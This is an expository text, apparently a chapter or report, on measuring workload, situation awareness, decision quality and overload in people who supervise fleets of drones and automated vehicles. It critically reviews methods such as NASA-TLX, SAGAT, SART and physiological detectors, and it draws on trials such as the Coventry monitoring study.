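People have no fixed internal scale for workload, so they compare a task with others they remember. A former fighter pilot and a former office worker may rate the same shift very differently. The collection method also affects ratings. In one of Hart and Staveland's tests, ratings entered on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings on paper, although both methods ranked the tasks in much the same way. If a company sets a limit of 70, switching between paper and computer could therefore move an operator's rating across it.

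A high workload score can come from having too much to do or too little. Hart notes that people may report very high workload in a dull monitoring task, because staying attentive is hard when nothing happens. Giving such an operator fewer drones could make the problem worse.

Published scores from similar jobs can partly substitute for a general threshold. Hertzum (2021), for example, reviewed scores for clinicians, which can show whether a hospital task is unusual for its field but are little help with drones. A better approach is to give all operators the same two reference sessions at the start, one easy and one clearly too hard, so that they share examples of low and high workload.

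### Finding a limit for one job

No general threshold exists, but a company can look for a limit for its own operators, equipment and tasks by plotting several measures against the number of drones to see where spare capacity runs out. In the invented results below, operators have two minutes to answer each request. They also press a button when a light appears on the screen, if they have attention to spare.

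| Drones | Requests answered in time | Lights answered | Routine checks completed | Weighted NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 96% | 98% | 35 |
| 4 | 99% | 88% | 97% | 48 |
| 6 | 98% | 62% | 90% | 61 |
| 8 | 96% | 12% | 64% | 72 |
| 10 | 78% | 4% | 31% | 74 |

The limit must be below eight drones. At eight, operators still handle requests acceptably, but they answer almost none of the lights and skip more than a third of their routine checks. They have almost no spare capacity left and are already neglecting one part of the job to keep up with another.

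Six drones is the next level down, but these figures are averages. If a quarter of the operators had run out of spare capacity with six drones, a limit of six would regularly overload them. The company could then choose four, or test five. Before the trial, it should decide what counts as too little spare capacity and what share of operators must stay above that level. Otherwise, it may be tempted to choose whatever rule permits the fleet it wants.

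The NASA-TLX score would have been a poor guide on its own. It rises by only two points between eight and ten drones, even though performance collapses there. The rise may be so small because operators with ten drones have given up on the checks and no longer count them as part of the work.

The result is a provisional limit for the conditions in the trial. Testing over full shifts is still needed to establish whether operators can sustain that workload for eight hours and respond to an unexpected failure.

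### When the measures disagree

Real results are rarely as orderly as the invented ones. Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX scores with performance on ten demanding tasks, using samples of more than 100 people. People who reported higher workload performed significantly worse on only four of the tasks. Even the strongest correlation, −0.35, accounts for only about 12% of the variance in performance. Comparing the same operator at different load levels may work better than comparing different operators, but ratings and performance can still diverge.

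In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), eight pairs of people steered a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear power plant, with each person controlling one robot. The pairs worked side by side with a shared display, apart with a shared display, and side by side with individual displays that showed only their own robot's camera view.

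| Average result | Side by side, shared display | Apart, shared display | Side by side, individual displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| NASA-TLX | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |

Among pairs sitting side by side, those with individual displays took 92 seconds longer than those with a shared display and had more than three times as many collisions. Yet their workload ratings were only 3.8 points higher, not a significant difference. Heart rate and other bodily signals did not differ significantly either. With only 16 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference in workload, but the difference in performance was much clearer.

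A likely explanation is that people with individual displays did not know what they were missing, and so had no reason to work harder. Harris and colleagues describe a similar result in simulated air combat, where pilots with a poor grasp of the tactical situation had low workload and performed poorly. The performance results suggest that operators with individual displays need a better view of what the other robot is doing before they take on an additional one. A manager who looked only at the workload ratings might conclude that they were already ready for it.

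## Measuring situation awareness and decisions in trials

Workload ratings can't show whether operators know what their vehicles are doing, so a trial has to test separately what operators know and how well they decide.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose an operator supervises six inspection drones in a simulator. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions, and the experimenter compares her answers with the true state of the simulation. Asking her to mark each drone on an empty map tests perception, asking which drones are in trouble tests comprehension, and asking which will run low on battery before they finish their routes tests projection. Xu and colleagues tested the FleetScape pilots in much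 the same way.

The questions should be relevant to the job, clear, and easy to mark as right or wrong, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. If drones 5 and 6 in a fleet of six are low on battery and the operator names 2 and 5, she has classified four drones correctly, or 67%. An operator who had no idea and answered "none" would also score 67%, so it is better to count missed problems and false alarms separately.

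The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The operator receives a spoken or written prompt and accepts it when she is ready for a question, such as "Which drone is closest to the closed airspace?" The experimenter records whether she answers correctly and how long she takes. An operator who already knows the answer might take two seconds, while one who has to search the map might take seven. SPAM gives credit for knowing where to look, which is reasonable when operators have screens to consult in their job. It also suits live operations, where experimenters cannot pause the traffic.

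The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks the operator to rate herself after the task. Its ten items fall into three groups: the demand the situation made on her attention, the supply of attention she had for it, and her understanding. One item might read "How complex was the situation with your six drones?" The total is:

SART score = understanding + supply − demand

Suppose she rates understanding at 15, supply at 20 and demand at 9, for a score of 26. In a busier session, she rates demand at 15 and the other two the same. Her score falls to 20, although she rated her understanding just as high.

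### How well the three methods work

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, summarizes two meta-analyses in which Endsley compared the methods. In one, Endsley counted how often SAGAT and SPAM each detected a difference in awareness that researchers had reason to expect, for example between experts and beginners. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies and SPAM in 64%. SAGAT detected the difference in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and a separate analysis of each question or level of awareness.

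Endsley found no harm to performance or workload from SAGAT's task freezes in any of the 11 studies that measured this, whereas SPAM had a negative effect in six of 15. Other reviews, however, describe SAGAT as intrusive. SPAM also lets an operator put off a question until she is less busy, so it may miss the moments when her awareness is worst. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, which seems right for a simulator trial.

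However, these percentages probably overstate how well both methods work. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was statistically significant. A study that analyzes ten independent questions at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one significant difference even if awareness never changed. This could also explain part of the rise from 85.5% to 94%, because using SAGAT as intended means analyzing the questions or levels separately, which gives each study more chances of a significant result. Endsley also invented SAGAT, so an independent analysis based on the size of the differences would be useful.

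Endsley's other meta-analysis compares self-ratings with tested awareness. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and SAGAT or SPAM, but most found no significant correlation. Small studies can easily miss a moderate correlation, so these results alone don't show that SART measures something different from SAGAT and SPAM. An experiment also described by Moens and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It used a test that records both whether people's answers are correct and how confident they are. SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased. Endsley concludes that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. People may also rate their awareness higher after a session that happened to go well.

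SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the trial, and designers can use it to learn whether operators feel in control. But it can't detect the most dangerous case, in which an operator is confident in a wrong understanding of the situation.

### A self-rating study of cars and drones

A recent experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and researchers to monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone, one at a time, while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Threats could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of each threat, or both. The screens were off when they used only the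 vest. After each trial they completed SART and the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness (SART), car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness (SART), drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the car. They reported higher awareness with the vest, alone or combined with the screens, than with the screens only, without a significant increase in workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

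The parts of the SART score are another reason for caution. With the drone, switching from screens to the vest raised the average score by 5.5 points. Lower ratings of demand accounted for 3.3 of those points, and higher ratings of understanding for only 2.0. Someone facing blank screens may find a situation less complex because she can see less of it. Across both vehicles, ratings of understanding were not significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. They were significantly higher when participants had both, which is better evidence that the vest helps.

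The gap between car and drone has a similar weakness. With screens only, the higher demand ratings for the drone were enough to account for the whole difference in awareness scores, and demand ratings rose and fell with workload ratings in every condition. A SART score would fall with rising demand whether or not people knew less. Awareness may still have been worse with the drone. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task.

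Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the threats after each trial, which could have tested their knowledge directly. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate these answers were, so it is unclear whether people with the vest located threats better or only felt surer about them. The vest also received perfect information from the simulator, while a real one would sometimes miss a threat or signal one that wasn't there. A supervisor of six drones would also have to work out which drone a vibration referred to.

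### Is situation awareness a cause or a label?

Some researchers object to the concept of situation awareness. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that it is a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain behavior but only renames it. Suppose a drone enters closed airspace and investigators blame the operator's loss of situation awareness. If their only evidence is that she failed to stop the drone, the explanation is circular. It also can't be shown to be wrong, because any error would count as proof of lost awareness. Moens and colleagues quote a similar view, that situation awareness is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

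Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance and use it to make falsifiable predictions. They also argued that the concept is useful for diagnosis, because poor awareness and high workload call for different remedies. An operator who doesn't know that a drone has stopped may need a better display, while one who knows but has no time to respond needs fewer drones.

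The reply holds for trials that test awareness before the outcome is known. If operators who fail a SAGAT question about closed airspace are more likely to send a drone into it a minute later, the finding is not circular. The reply is much weaker after an accident, because nobody questioned the operator at the time. In the Austin school bus case, saying that the remote assistant lacked awareness adds nothing to the fact that the answer was wrong. An investigator would have to find out what the video showed, how long the assistant looked at it and how the assistant understood the question.

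Situation awareness predicts performance only moderately. Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the relationship from 38 of the papers Endsley had used. The average correlation was 0.46 when they counted only the statistically significant results, as Endsley had done, and 0.29 when they included all 241 results. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variance in performance. Individual results varied so much that the correlation in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.19 and 0.66. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate association. A high awareness score is therefore not enough to show that operators make good decisions.

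### Measuring decisions

An operator can make two kinds of mistake about a vehicle that has stopped. She can fail to help one that needs it (a missed intervention) or help one that would have continued by itself (a needless intervention). A single accuracy figure hides the difference. Suppose two operators each see 60 stops, 12 of which require help:

| | Missed | Needless | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
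| Operator A | 1 of 12 | 9 of 48 | 83% |
| Operator B | 3 of 12 | 1 of 48 | 93% |

Operator B is right more often but leaves three vehicles without help. Operator A avoids two of those misses but makes eight more needless interventions, so A's decisions are better if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a needless intervention. A miss would certainly be that harmful for a car stuck on a railway crossing, but it might not be for a delivery robot waiting on an empty pavement. The task analysis should specify how harmful each error is before the trial starts.

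Speed matters too, but only for correct decisions, since an operator can answer quickly by guessing. Timing should start when the problem first becomes visible on her display. Starting when she first looks at the vehicle leaves out the time before she noticed the problem, which was the largest part of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured. An average over correct decisions also leaves out problems she never resolved. The share of problems she decides correctly before the deadline accounts for both her speed and the problems she left unresolved.

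Recovery time after a failure should be measured across the whole fleet. Suppose the power-line pilot takes over a faulty drone and stabilizes it in 15 seconds, then needs another 50 seconds to discover that a second drone has stopped and to restart it. Her recovery time is 65 seconds. The task analysis included time for catching up on the other drones, but its length was unknown. A trial can estimate it by freezing the simulation at different times after a takeover and asking the pilot about the drones she was not flying.

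### How long it takes to understand an unfamiliar scene

A remote assistant often joins a trip with no knowledge of what has just happened. British guidance nevertheless expects a remote operator to match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car, as Clare Mutzenich and colleagues report in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021). They collected these estimates from research on driving:

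- People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road.
- They needed 20 seconds or more to judge how fast other cars were moving relative to their own.
- Drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of hazards that were still developing.
- In simulators, people took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over the driving.

The times come from separate experiments with different tasks, so it would be wrong to add them up or treat them as successive stages. The last one measures confidence, which may come before or after understanding. None of the experiments tested remote operators, who see the road through cameras and can't feel the car move. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, expects remote operators to need longer.

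In the fan-out example, adding even 20 seconds to each interaction would reduce the maximum number of drones the operator can supervise from ten to five.

Mutzenich also tested whether a different display would help. In one experiment, about 94 people answered questions about driving videos, and they did worse when the display included a rear-view picture. More video can therefore make awareness worse, perhaps because each extra picture takes attention from the others. In another experiment, with 52 people, viewers of 360-degree video chose the right response faster and more often in a headset than on a screen. Participants in both experiments watched recordings and had no vehicle to control, so a company would need to repeat the comparisons with its own task.

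Standard questions may also miss things that operators notice. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich and colleagues stopped eight driving videos and asked ten people to describe, in their own words, what was happening and what could happen next. The answers helped the researchers decide what later questions should cover. A company could develop questions the same way, then show operators unfamiliar scenes for 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds before asking those questions. Its capacity calculations should allow at least the shortest viewing time after which nearly all operators answer correctly.

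### The Coventry trial

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University argue in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) that the range is wide largely because most earlier studies mixed monitoring with interaction, which varies in length. They therefore tested monitoring alone.

Twenty-four experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring watched videos of simulated cars driving around Coventry, in four 15-minute runs with three, five, seven and nine cars. When a car seemed stuck, the participant passed it to an imaginary standby driver and went back to watching. Most stops were ordinary, such as those at traffic lights. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop meant to prompt a handover, such as staying put after the light had turned green. On average, a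 participant would have seen four or five of these longer stops with three cars and 13 or 14 with nine. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) gives further details of the design.

Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) recommends five cars and gives an average response time of 13 seconds. Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, participants tended to micromanage and handed over cars that did not need help.

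Coventry University says that performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars, but according to the journal article's abstract, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine without significant degradation. Both accounts could be true if the drop was sizable but not statistically significant, which is quite possible with 24 people. Either way, a 15-minute run can't show that supervising nine cars is safe for a whole shift. The cause of any drop is also uncertain, because all the videos shared one 50-inch screen and each picture was smaller when there were more cars.

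The needless handovers followed a clear pattern:

| Reason for the stop | Share of needless handovers | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 s |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 s |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 s |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 s |

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to hand it over (a correlation of 0.83). During passenger stops, they could not see whether passengers were making progress, and one participant said they began to suspect a malfunction as time passed. A camera inside the car or a message such as "passenger boarding" might prevent many of these handovers in fleets of any size.

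Participants also relied heavily on the cars' messages. When a car's message included a request for help, they handed the car over 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the car alone 94% of the time. The trial therefore partly tested how well participants read messages. Supervision is harder when a car is stuck but doesn't detect it, and the overall figures could look good even if participants handled those cases badly.

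In Bogg and Birrell's trial, an amber border normally appeared around a car's picture after the car had been stationary for ten seconds, but they left it out for one long stop in each run. Participants intervened more often without the border, both when the car needed help and when it did not, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The border seems to have reassured people that the car was aware of its situation, which reduced needless handovers but also prevented some necessary ones. However, the stop without a border was always the last one for that car, so its position in the run may have contributed to the difference.

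Bogg and Birrell tested only odd numbers of cars, so the best fleet size for this task could as easily be four or six as five. A larger problem is that the participant's work on a car ended with the handover, so the result may not hold for operators who also intervene. Remote assistants in Schrank and colleagues' experiment took about 44 seconds to resolve a request. At the Coventry rate of one long stop per car every ten minutes, an operator who resolved each stop herself would be occupied for 37% of the time with five cars and 51% with seven. During that time she would hardly be watching the other cars, and would miss problems that a full-time monitor would catch.

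Staffing estimates also have to include the standby driver's time. Five cars would produce a handover every two minutes on average, even without the unnecessary ones. If each handover took the driver 161 seconds, the average in the remote driving study that Nickerson and Skiena cite, one driver could not keep up. Five cars would then need a monitor and at least two drivers. Problems were made frequent in the trial to keep participants engaged, and cars in service may need help much less often. A company would have to measure how often its cars need help and how long its interventions take before it could calculate how many staff five cars require.

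## Detecting overload during live operation

An operator who coped with six drones in a trial may still be overloaded on a windy day or after a bad night's sleep. Nobody can freeze her screens or hand her a questionnaire at the busiest moment of a live operation, so software has to infer her state from what it can record while she works. This is still mostly a research topic, and Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) report in *Windows into the mind* that no assistance system in aircraft yet adapts to the pilot's state.

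### Which signs appear first

| Sign | When it usually appears | What it costs to collect |
|---|---|---|
| More requests, longer queue | Before or as load rises | Almost nothing, since the control software already logs requests |
| Changed behavior | While the operator is still coping | Little for clicks and messages, more for gaze, which needs an eye tracker |
| Body signals | Seconds to minutes after load rises | Sensors, setup time, calibration and the operator's consent |
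| Errors and missed deadlines | After spare capacity has run out | Little to record, but the error itself may be expensive |

The signs of overload can appear in different orders. An operator's pupils may widen before they postpone any tasks, whereas heart rate and breathing can take minutes to settle at a new level.

Demand is the easiest sign of overload to measure and sometimes the clearest. If three drones send requests for a detour decision at the same moment and the operator needs 20 seconds for each, she will miss a 40-second deadline for the third. She is overloaded in the sense that matters for safety, even if she feels fine. Software can predict the missed deadline as soon as the requests arrive, without any data on her state.

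In *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025) similarly infer the workload of pilots in a simulator from signals external to the pilot.

But a queue shows neither how hard each request is nor which drones need help without asking for it. It may also empty before the operator has recovered. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants named its color and rated their workload. After a small drop in the number of drones, they tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the number had stayed the same. The effect was modest and disappeared after larger drops. Software should still not assume that an operator is ready for more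 work as soon as her queue empties.

An operator near her limit may save effort by watching two drones and neglecting the other four, putting off routine checks, or answering a colleague with "wait" instead of a sentence. A log can show that she normally opens each drone's camera view every three minutes and has not opened one of them for eight minutes. The gap may have another cause, such as the drone being parked for charging, so the software also needs data on what the drones are doing.

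Narrowed scanning is not always a reliable sign of overload. Hamann and colleagues found no change in where airline pilots looked, or in how often they shifted their gaze, across four levels of task difficulty. The task used only a few displays, so the pilots had little scanning to cut back. A supervisor with a dozen camera views might scan less widely as difficulty increases.

### What the body signals measure

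Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp, which contain rhythms at different frequencies. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head and measures how much of it comes back. Blood absorbs light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so this measurement shows how active the outer part of the brain is beneath the sensor.

| Signal | Usual change as load rises | What else can change it |
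|---|---|---|
| EEG | Theta rhythm (4–8 hertz) strengthens at the front of the head, alpha (8–12 hertz) weakens farther back | Fatigue, mind wandering, negative emotion, frequent task switching |
| fNIRS | More oxygenated and less deoxygenated blood in the frontal cortex | Fatigue, heartbeat, breathing, movement, room light |
| Pupil size | Pupil widens | Lighting, physical state |
| Heart | Rate rises, and the time between beats varies less | Physical effort, stress |
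| Speech | Speaking rate, pitch and loudness may change | Personal speaking style, background noise |

Fatigue is a particular problem for EEG because it strengthens both theta and alpha. High workload weakens alpha, so the two effects on alpha can cancel out, and a tired, overloaded operator may look normal. Hamann and Carstengerdes tried to separate workload from fatigue with two experiments in the same simulator. In one they varied task difficulty for 35 people, and in the other they kept it constant for 90 minutes. Frontal theta rose with both difficulty and fatigue. The fNIRS results were inconclusive. The researchers conclude that frontal brain activity indicates rising demand but cannot identify its cause, even in a laboratory.

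Hamann and colleagues compared eight kinds of measurement in 14 airline pilots during one simulated flight with four difficulty levels. Of the six possible pairs of levels, deoxygenated blood on the left side of the frontal cortex differed significantly in five, heart rate in four and the best theta measurement in three.

Heart-rate variability did worse than the paper's summary suggests. Of the heart-rate variability measures, only the average time between beats distinguished any pair, and that is heart rate expressed another way. The measures of how much that time varies did not distinguish any pair.

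These are differences between group averages over five-minute blocks, and a signal that differs reliably between conditions can still be a poor guide to one person's workload at a given moment. The pilots' hearts beat about eight times a minute faster in the hardest condition than in the easiest, but climbing a flight of stairs can raise an operator's heart rate by the same amount.

### From raw signal to estimate

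A live detector has to turn these signals into a decision, usually in six steps.

1. **Cleaning.** The software removes what does not come from the brain or heart. For the EEG, Hamann and colleagues filtered out very slow and very fast signals and electrical hum, then removed the traces of eye movements. They relied partly on expert judgment, which a live system would have to replace with automatic rules.
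2. **Time windows.** The software divides the signal into short stretches. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, a system that adapts to a supervisor's workload, used 30 seconds of heart, breathing, posture and sound data at a time. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but a later warning.
3. **Features.** Each window becomes a few numbers, such as the average heart rate and whether it is rising.
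4. **Individual calibration.** The software compares these numbers with the operator's own normal values. Suppose her heart rate is 74. If it is usually 64 when she is calm, with a standard deviation of 4, it is now 2.5 standard deviations above normal. For a colleague whose calm rate is 76, the same 74 would be unremarkable.
5. **Classifier.** A program trained on labeled examples estimates the workload from the features.
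6. **Threshold.** The system reports overload when the estimate passes a set value. A lower threshold catches more overload but also raises more false alarms.

Heard and colleagues took the labels in step 5 from IMPRINT Pro, a modeling tool that assigns a workload value to each activity. A classifier trained on these labels learns how much load a task should cause, so it may never learn to recognize when an operator struggles with an easy task or finds a hard one simple.

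### Tests with new people, days and tasks

A useful detector has to work for newly hired operators, on different days and after the job changes. The main 2025 tests used one simulated aircraft and measured how well the methods work when an operator divides attention among several tasks, such as steering, managing fuel and answering the radio. They did not test the methods with a fleet.

In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2025) tried to predict future workload. Their 64 participants wore sensors for the heart, eyes, muscles, movement and voice, and software estimated seven kinds of load from the readings. Giolando and Adams trained the prediction program on some participants and tested it on others. They compared its predictions of overall workload with the values from the task model and with a simple rule that workload will stay the same.

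| Time ahead | Correlation for the simple rule | Correlation with four minutes of past estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 2 minutes | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 4 minutes | 0.14 | 0.57 |

A four-minute warning would be very useful, but the experiment's timetable may explain much of this result. The difficulty changed every 7.5 minutes. If it had not changed during the past four minutes, the next change was at most 3.5 minutes away, and the program could have learned to predict it. With two minutes of past estimates or less, the correlation for a four-minute prediction was only 0.21 to 0.26. Hailstorms and airspace closures occur at irregular times, so the test needs repeating with irregularly timed changes in difficulty.

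Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025), in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, estimated the workload of speaking from microphone audio. Their software measured speaking rate, pitch, loudness and the share of time the person spent talking, using five seconds of sound at a time. In separate tests, its estimates had correlations with the task model of 0.09 on a new day, 0.08 on new people and between 0.04 and 0.07 on a different job, all close to no relationship.

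Faulty labels may cause more of the error than the software does. In the task model, people answered each radio call on schedule, but in practice some answered late and others not at all. When Fortune and colleagues kept only the moments when the model and the voice detector agreed on whether someone was speaking, the typical error for new people fell from 330% of the average load to 25%. But this selection removes many of the errors by design, so the true accuracy is unknown.

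Different kinds of load call for different help, so it is useful to measure them separately. An operator on a phone call may miss an audible alarm but still notice a light. *A Diagnostic Human Workload Assessment Algorithm for Human-Robot Teams* (Heard, Heald and colleagues, 2018) estimated mental load from heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin temperature. For physical load, it replaced heart-rate variability with breathing and posture. In the study, 30 people supervised a simulated aircraft, and 18 others worked beside a robot on emergency-response tasks.

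When the researchers trained and tested the algorithm on aircraft supervision, it identified the level of mental load correctly 98% of the time and the overall load 100% of the time. The 100% figure is partly circular because visual, auditory and speech load came directly from the task model, which also supplied the correct answers.

An algorithm trained on data from the work beside the robot did much worse with the aircraft supervisors. It was right 63% of the time for mental load and 67% for overall load, and it could not recognize overload. There were three load levels, each with a trial of the same length, so a program that missed every overload but always got the other two levels right would also score 67%. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a detector can recognize overload.

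Transfer in the other direction worked better, with 90% accuracy for overall load. Training on both jobs raised accuracy to at least 95% on each. A company should therefore include data from its own job in the training set and ask specifically for the overload detection rate. Poor transfer could also have distorted the workload estimates in the field exercise with about 100 robots, because the algorithm used there was trained on a different job.

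### Tests with several drones

*Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) comes closer to fleet supervision. Fourteen volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while cooperating with three drones on a search and rescue mission. They searched images for people when a drone sent a request, remembered radio channels and avoided restricted zones. Each volunteer completed four eight-minute missions, two easy and two hard.

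The best classifiers distinguished easy from hard missions 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Heart signals alone did as well as heart, brain and eye signals together. But in that evaluation the researchers chose the test samples at random from the whole session, so a window of data from the tenth minute could be in the test set while its neighbors were in the training set. This makes the task easier because body signals drift over time.

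When Singh and colleagues separated training and test data by time, as live use would require, the classifier's accuracy fell significantly. Accuracy was 59.8% for people who were not in the training data and lower for later data from people who were, so individual training gave no advantage.

EEG classifiers show a similar drop in accuracy in realistic work. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, reviewed 83 studies. Among the best classifiers, accuracy was significantly lower when people did several tasks at once and the researchers varied load by making the tasks more frequent, as happens to a supervisor when more drones request help. Some of the reviewers work for mBrainTrain, which makes EEG equipment, so they had no obvious interest in reporting this weakness.

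Research on measuring operators' brain activity while they supervise swarms is at an earlier stage. Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, proposed a display that simplifies itself when fNIRS indicates high load. They recorded one participant, a member of the research team, assigning simulated drones to tasks individually or in clusters on a heat map. With both displays, activity tended to increase in a frontal area involved in working memory and decision-making. The recording tested feasibility and did not include a working overload detector.

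Combining body signals with information about the work seems more promising than adding another brain sensor. Kostenko, Rauffet and Coppin (2022), in *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, used both to sort the states of 22 people monitoring a simulated drone swarm into three levels. Context helps distinguish high workload from fatigue. In an example from Hamann and Carstengerdes, frontal brain activity and a rising heart rate during a series of system failure messages probably indicate high workload, while the same brain activity after several uneventful hours more likely indicates fatigue. The overload model by Breslow and colleagues also combined the operator's gaze with the time left to act.

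### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Overload is rare in a well-staffed control room, which makes it hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 24 minutes (5%) of a 480-minute shift, and a detector checks her state once a minute. The detector flags 85% of the overloaded minutes (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 90% of the others (its specificity).

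True alarms: 24 × 0.85 ≈ 20

False alarms: 456 × 0.10 ≈ 46

The operator gets about 66 alarms in a shift, one every seven minutes, and more than two-thirds of them are false. The detector's overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% that a detector would achieve by never raising an alarm.

The company could require two flagged minutes in a row before the alarm sounds. The next table assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent from one minute to the next and that the 24 overloaded minutes come in six separate four-minute episodes. The last two rows show the results for shorter episodes.

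| | Alarm after one minute | Alarm after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per shift | 20 | 14 |
| False alarms per shift | 46 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 31% | 73% |
| Chance of catching a four-minute episode | Almost 100% | 94% |
| Chance of catching a two-minute episode | 98% | 74% |
| Chance of catching a one-minute episode | 85% | 9% |

The stricter rule removes nearly 90% of the false alarms and still catches most of the long episodes, but it misses nearly all the very short ones and usually delays the warning by at least a minute. That delay is too long when a drone needs an answer within 40 seconds, so only the queue can give a useful warning in that case.

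The gain would be smaller in practice because false alarms tend to persist. If an operator's heart rate is high because she has a cold, it will still be high a minute later. If 60% of false alarms were followed by another, the stricter rule would leave about 27 instead of 5.

SAHRTA used a similar rule. It estimated workload every five seconds and treated the operator as overloaded only after three estimates in a row indicated overload, to stop the automation from switching on and off repeatedly. But each estimate covered a 30-second window, so the first and third shared 20 seconds of data, which makes the three much weaker confirmation than readings from windows that don't overlap.

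Another option is to use body signals only when a simpler sign, such as a long queue, already suggests trouble. Suppose the queue is long for 60 minutes of the shift, and those minutes include 20 of the 24 overloaded ones. A detector active only then would give about 17 true alarms and 4 false ones, with no added delay. The number of false alarms would probably be higher in practice, since a busy operator who is coping well looks much like an overloaded one. The detector would also miss any overload caused by a single difficult problem with no queue behind it. This is still the best starting point for most control rooms, because it needs no new sensor until the queue data have proved insufficient.

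The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Hamann and Carstengerdes point out that a system that only informs the pilot can work with a rough sign of rising demand, whereas one that takes over the flight must be highly accurate and must identify the reason for the change.

### Recognizing underload

An operator with too little to do shows few warning signs. Her queue is empty, and she makes no errors because she has no tasks to perform. Mind wandering can strengthen the alpha rhythm, but fatigue does too, and a low heart rate is just as typical of someone who is relaxed but attentive.

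SAHRTA recognized underload as well as overload, but the easy condition in its test lasted only 7.5 minutes at a time and still included about one out-of-range light or gauge every minute. Some control rooms are quieter than that at night, and the test can't show whether the system would recognize inattention after three quiet hours.

The software could instead record how long it has been since the operator last took an action that required thought, and how quickly she answers an occasional real question. Mouse movements alone are a poor measure because people soon learn to nudge the mouse to prevent alerts. A slow answer after a long quiet period is a reason to check on her, although it can't show whether she is bored, sleepy or out of the room.

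### Wearing the sensors for a whole shift

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and people will tolerate equipment for an hour that they would refuse to wear every day. The airline pilots wore EEG electrodes, fNIRS sensors, eye-tracking glasses, a chest strap, a blood pressure cuff and sensors on one hand. Hamann and colleagues left out six electrodes to make room for the glasses, and they suspect that infrared light from the glasses disturbed the fNIRS readings.

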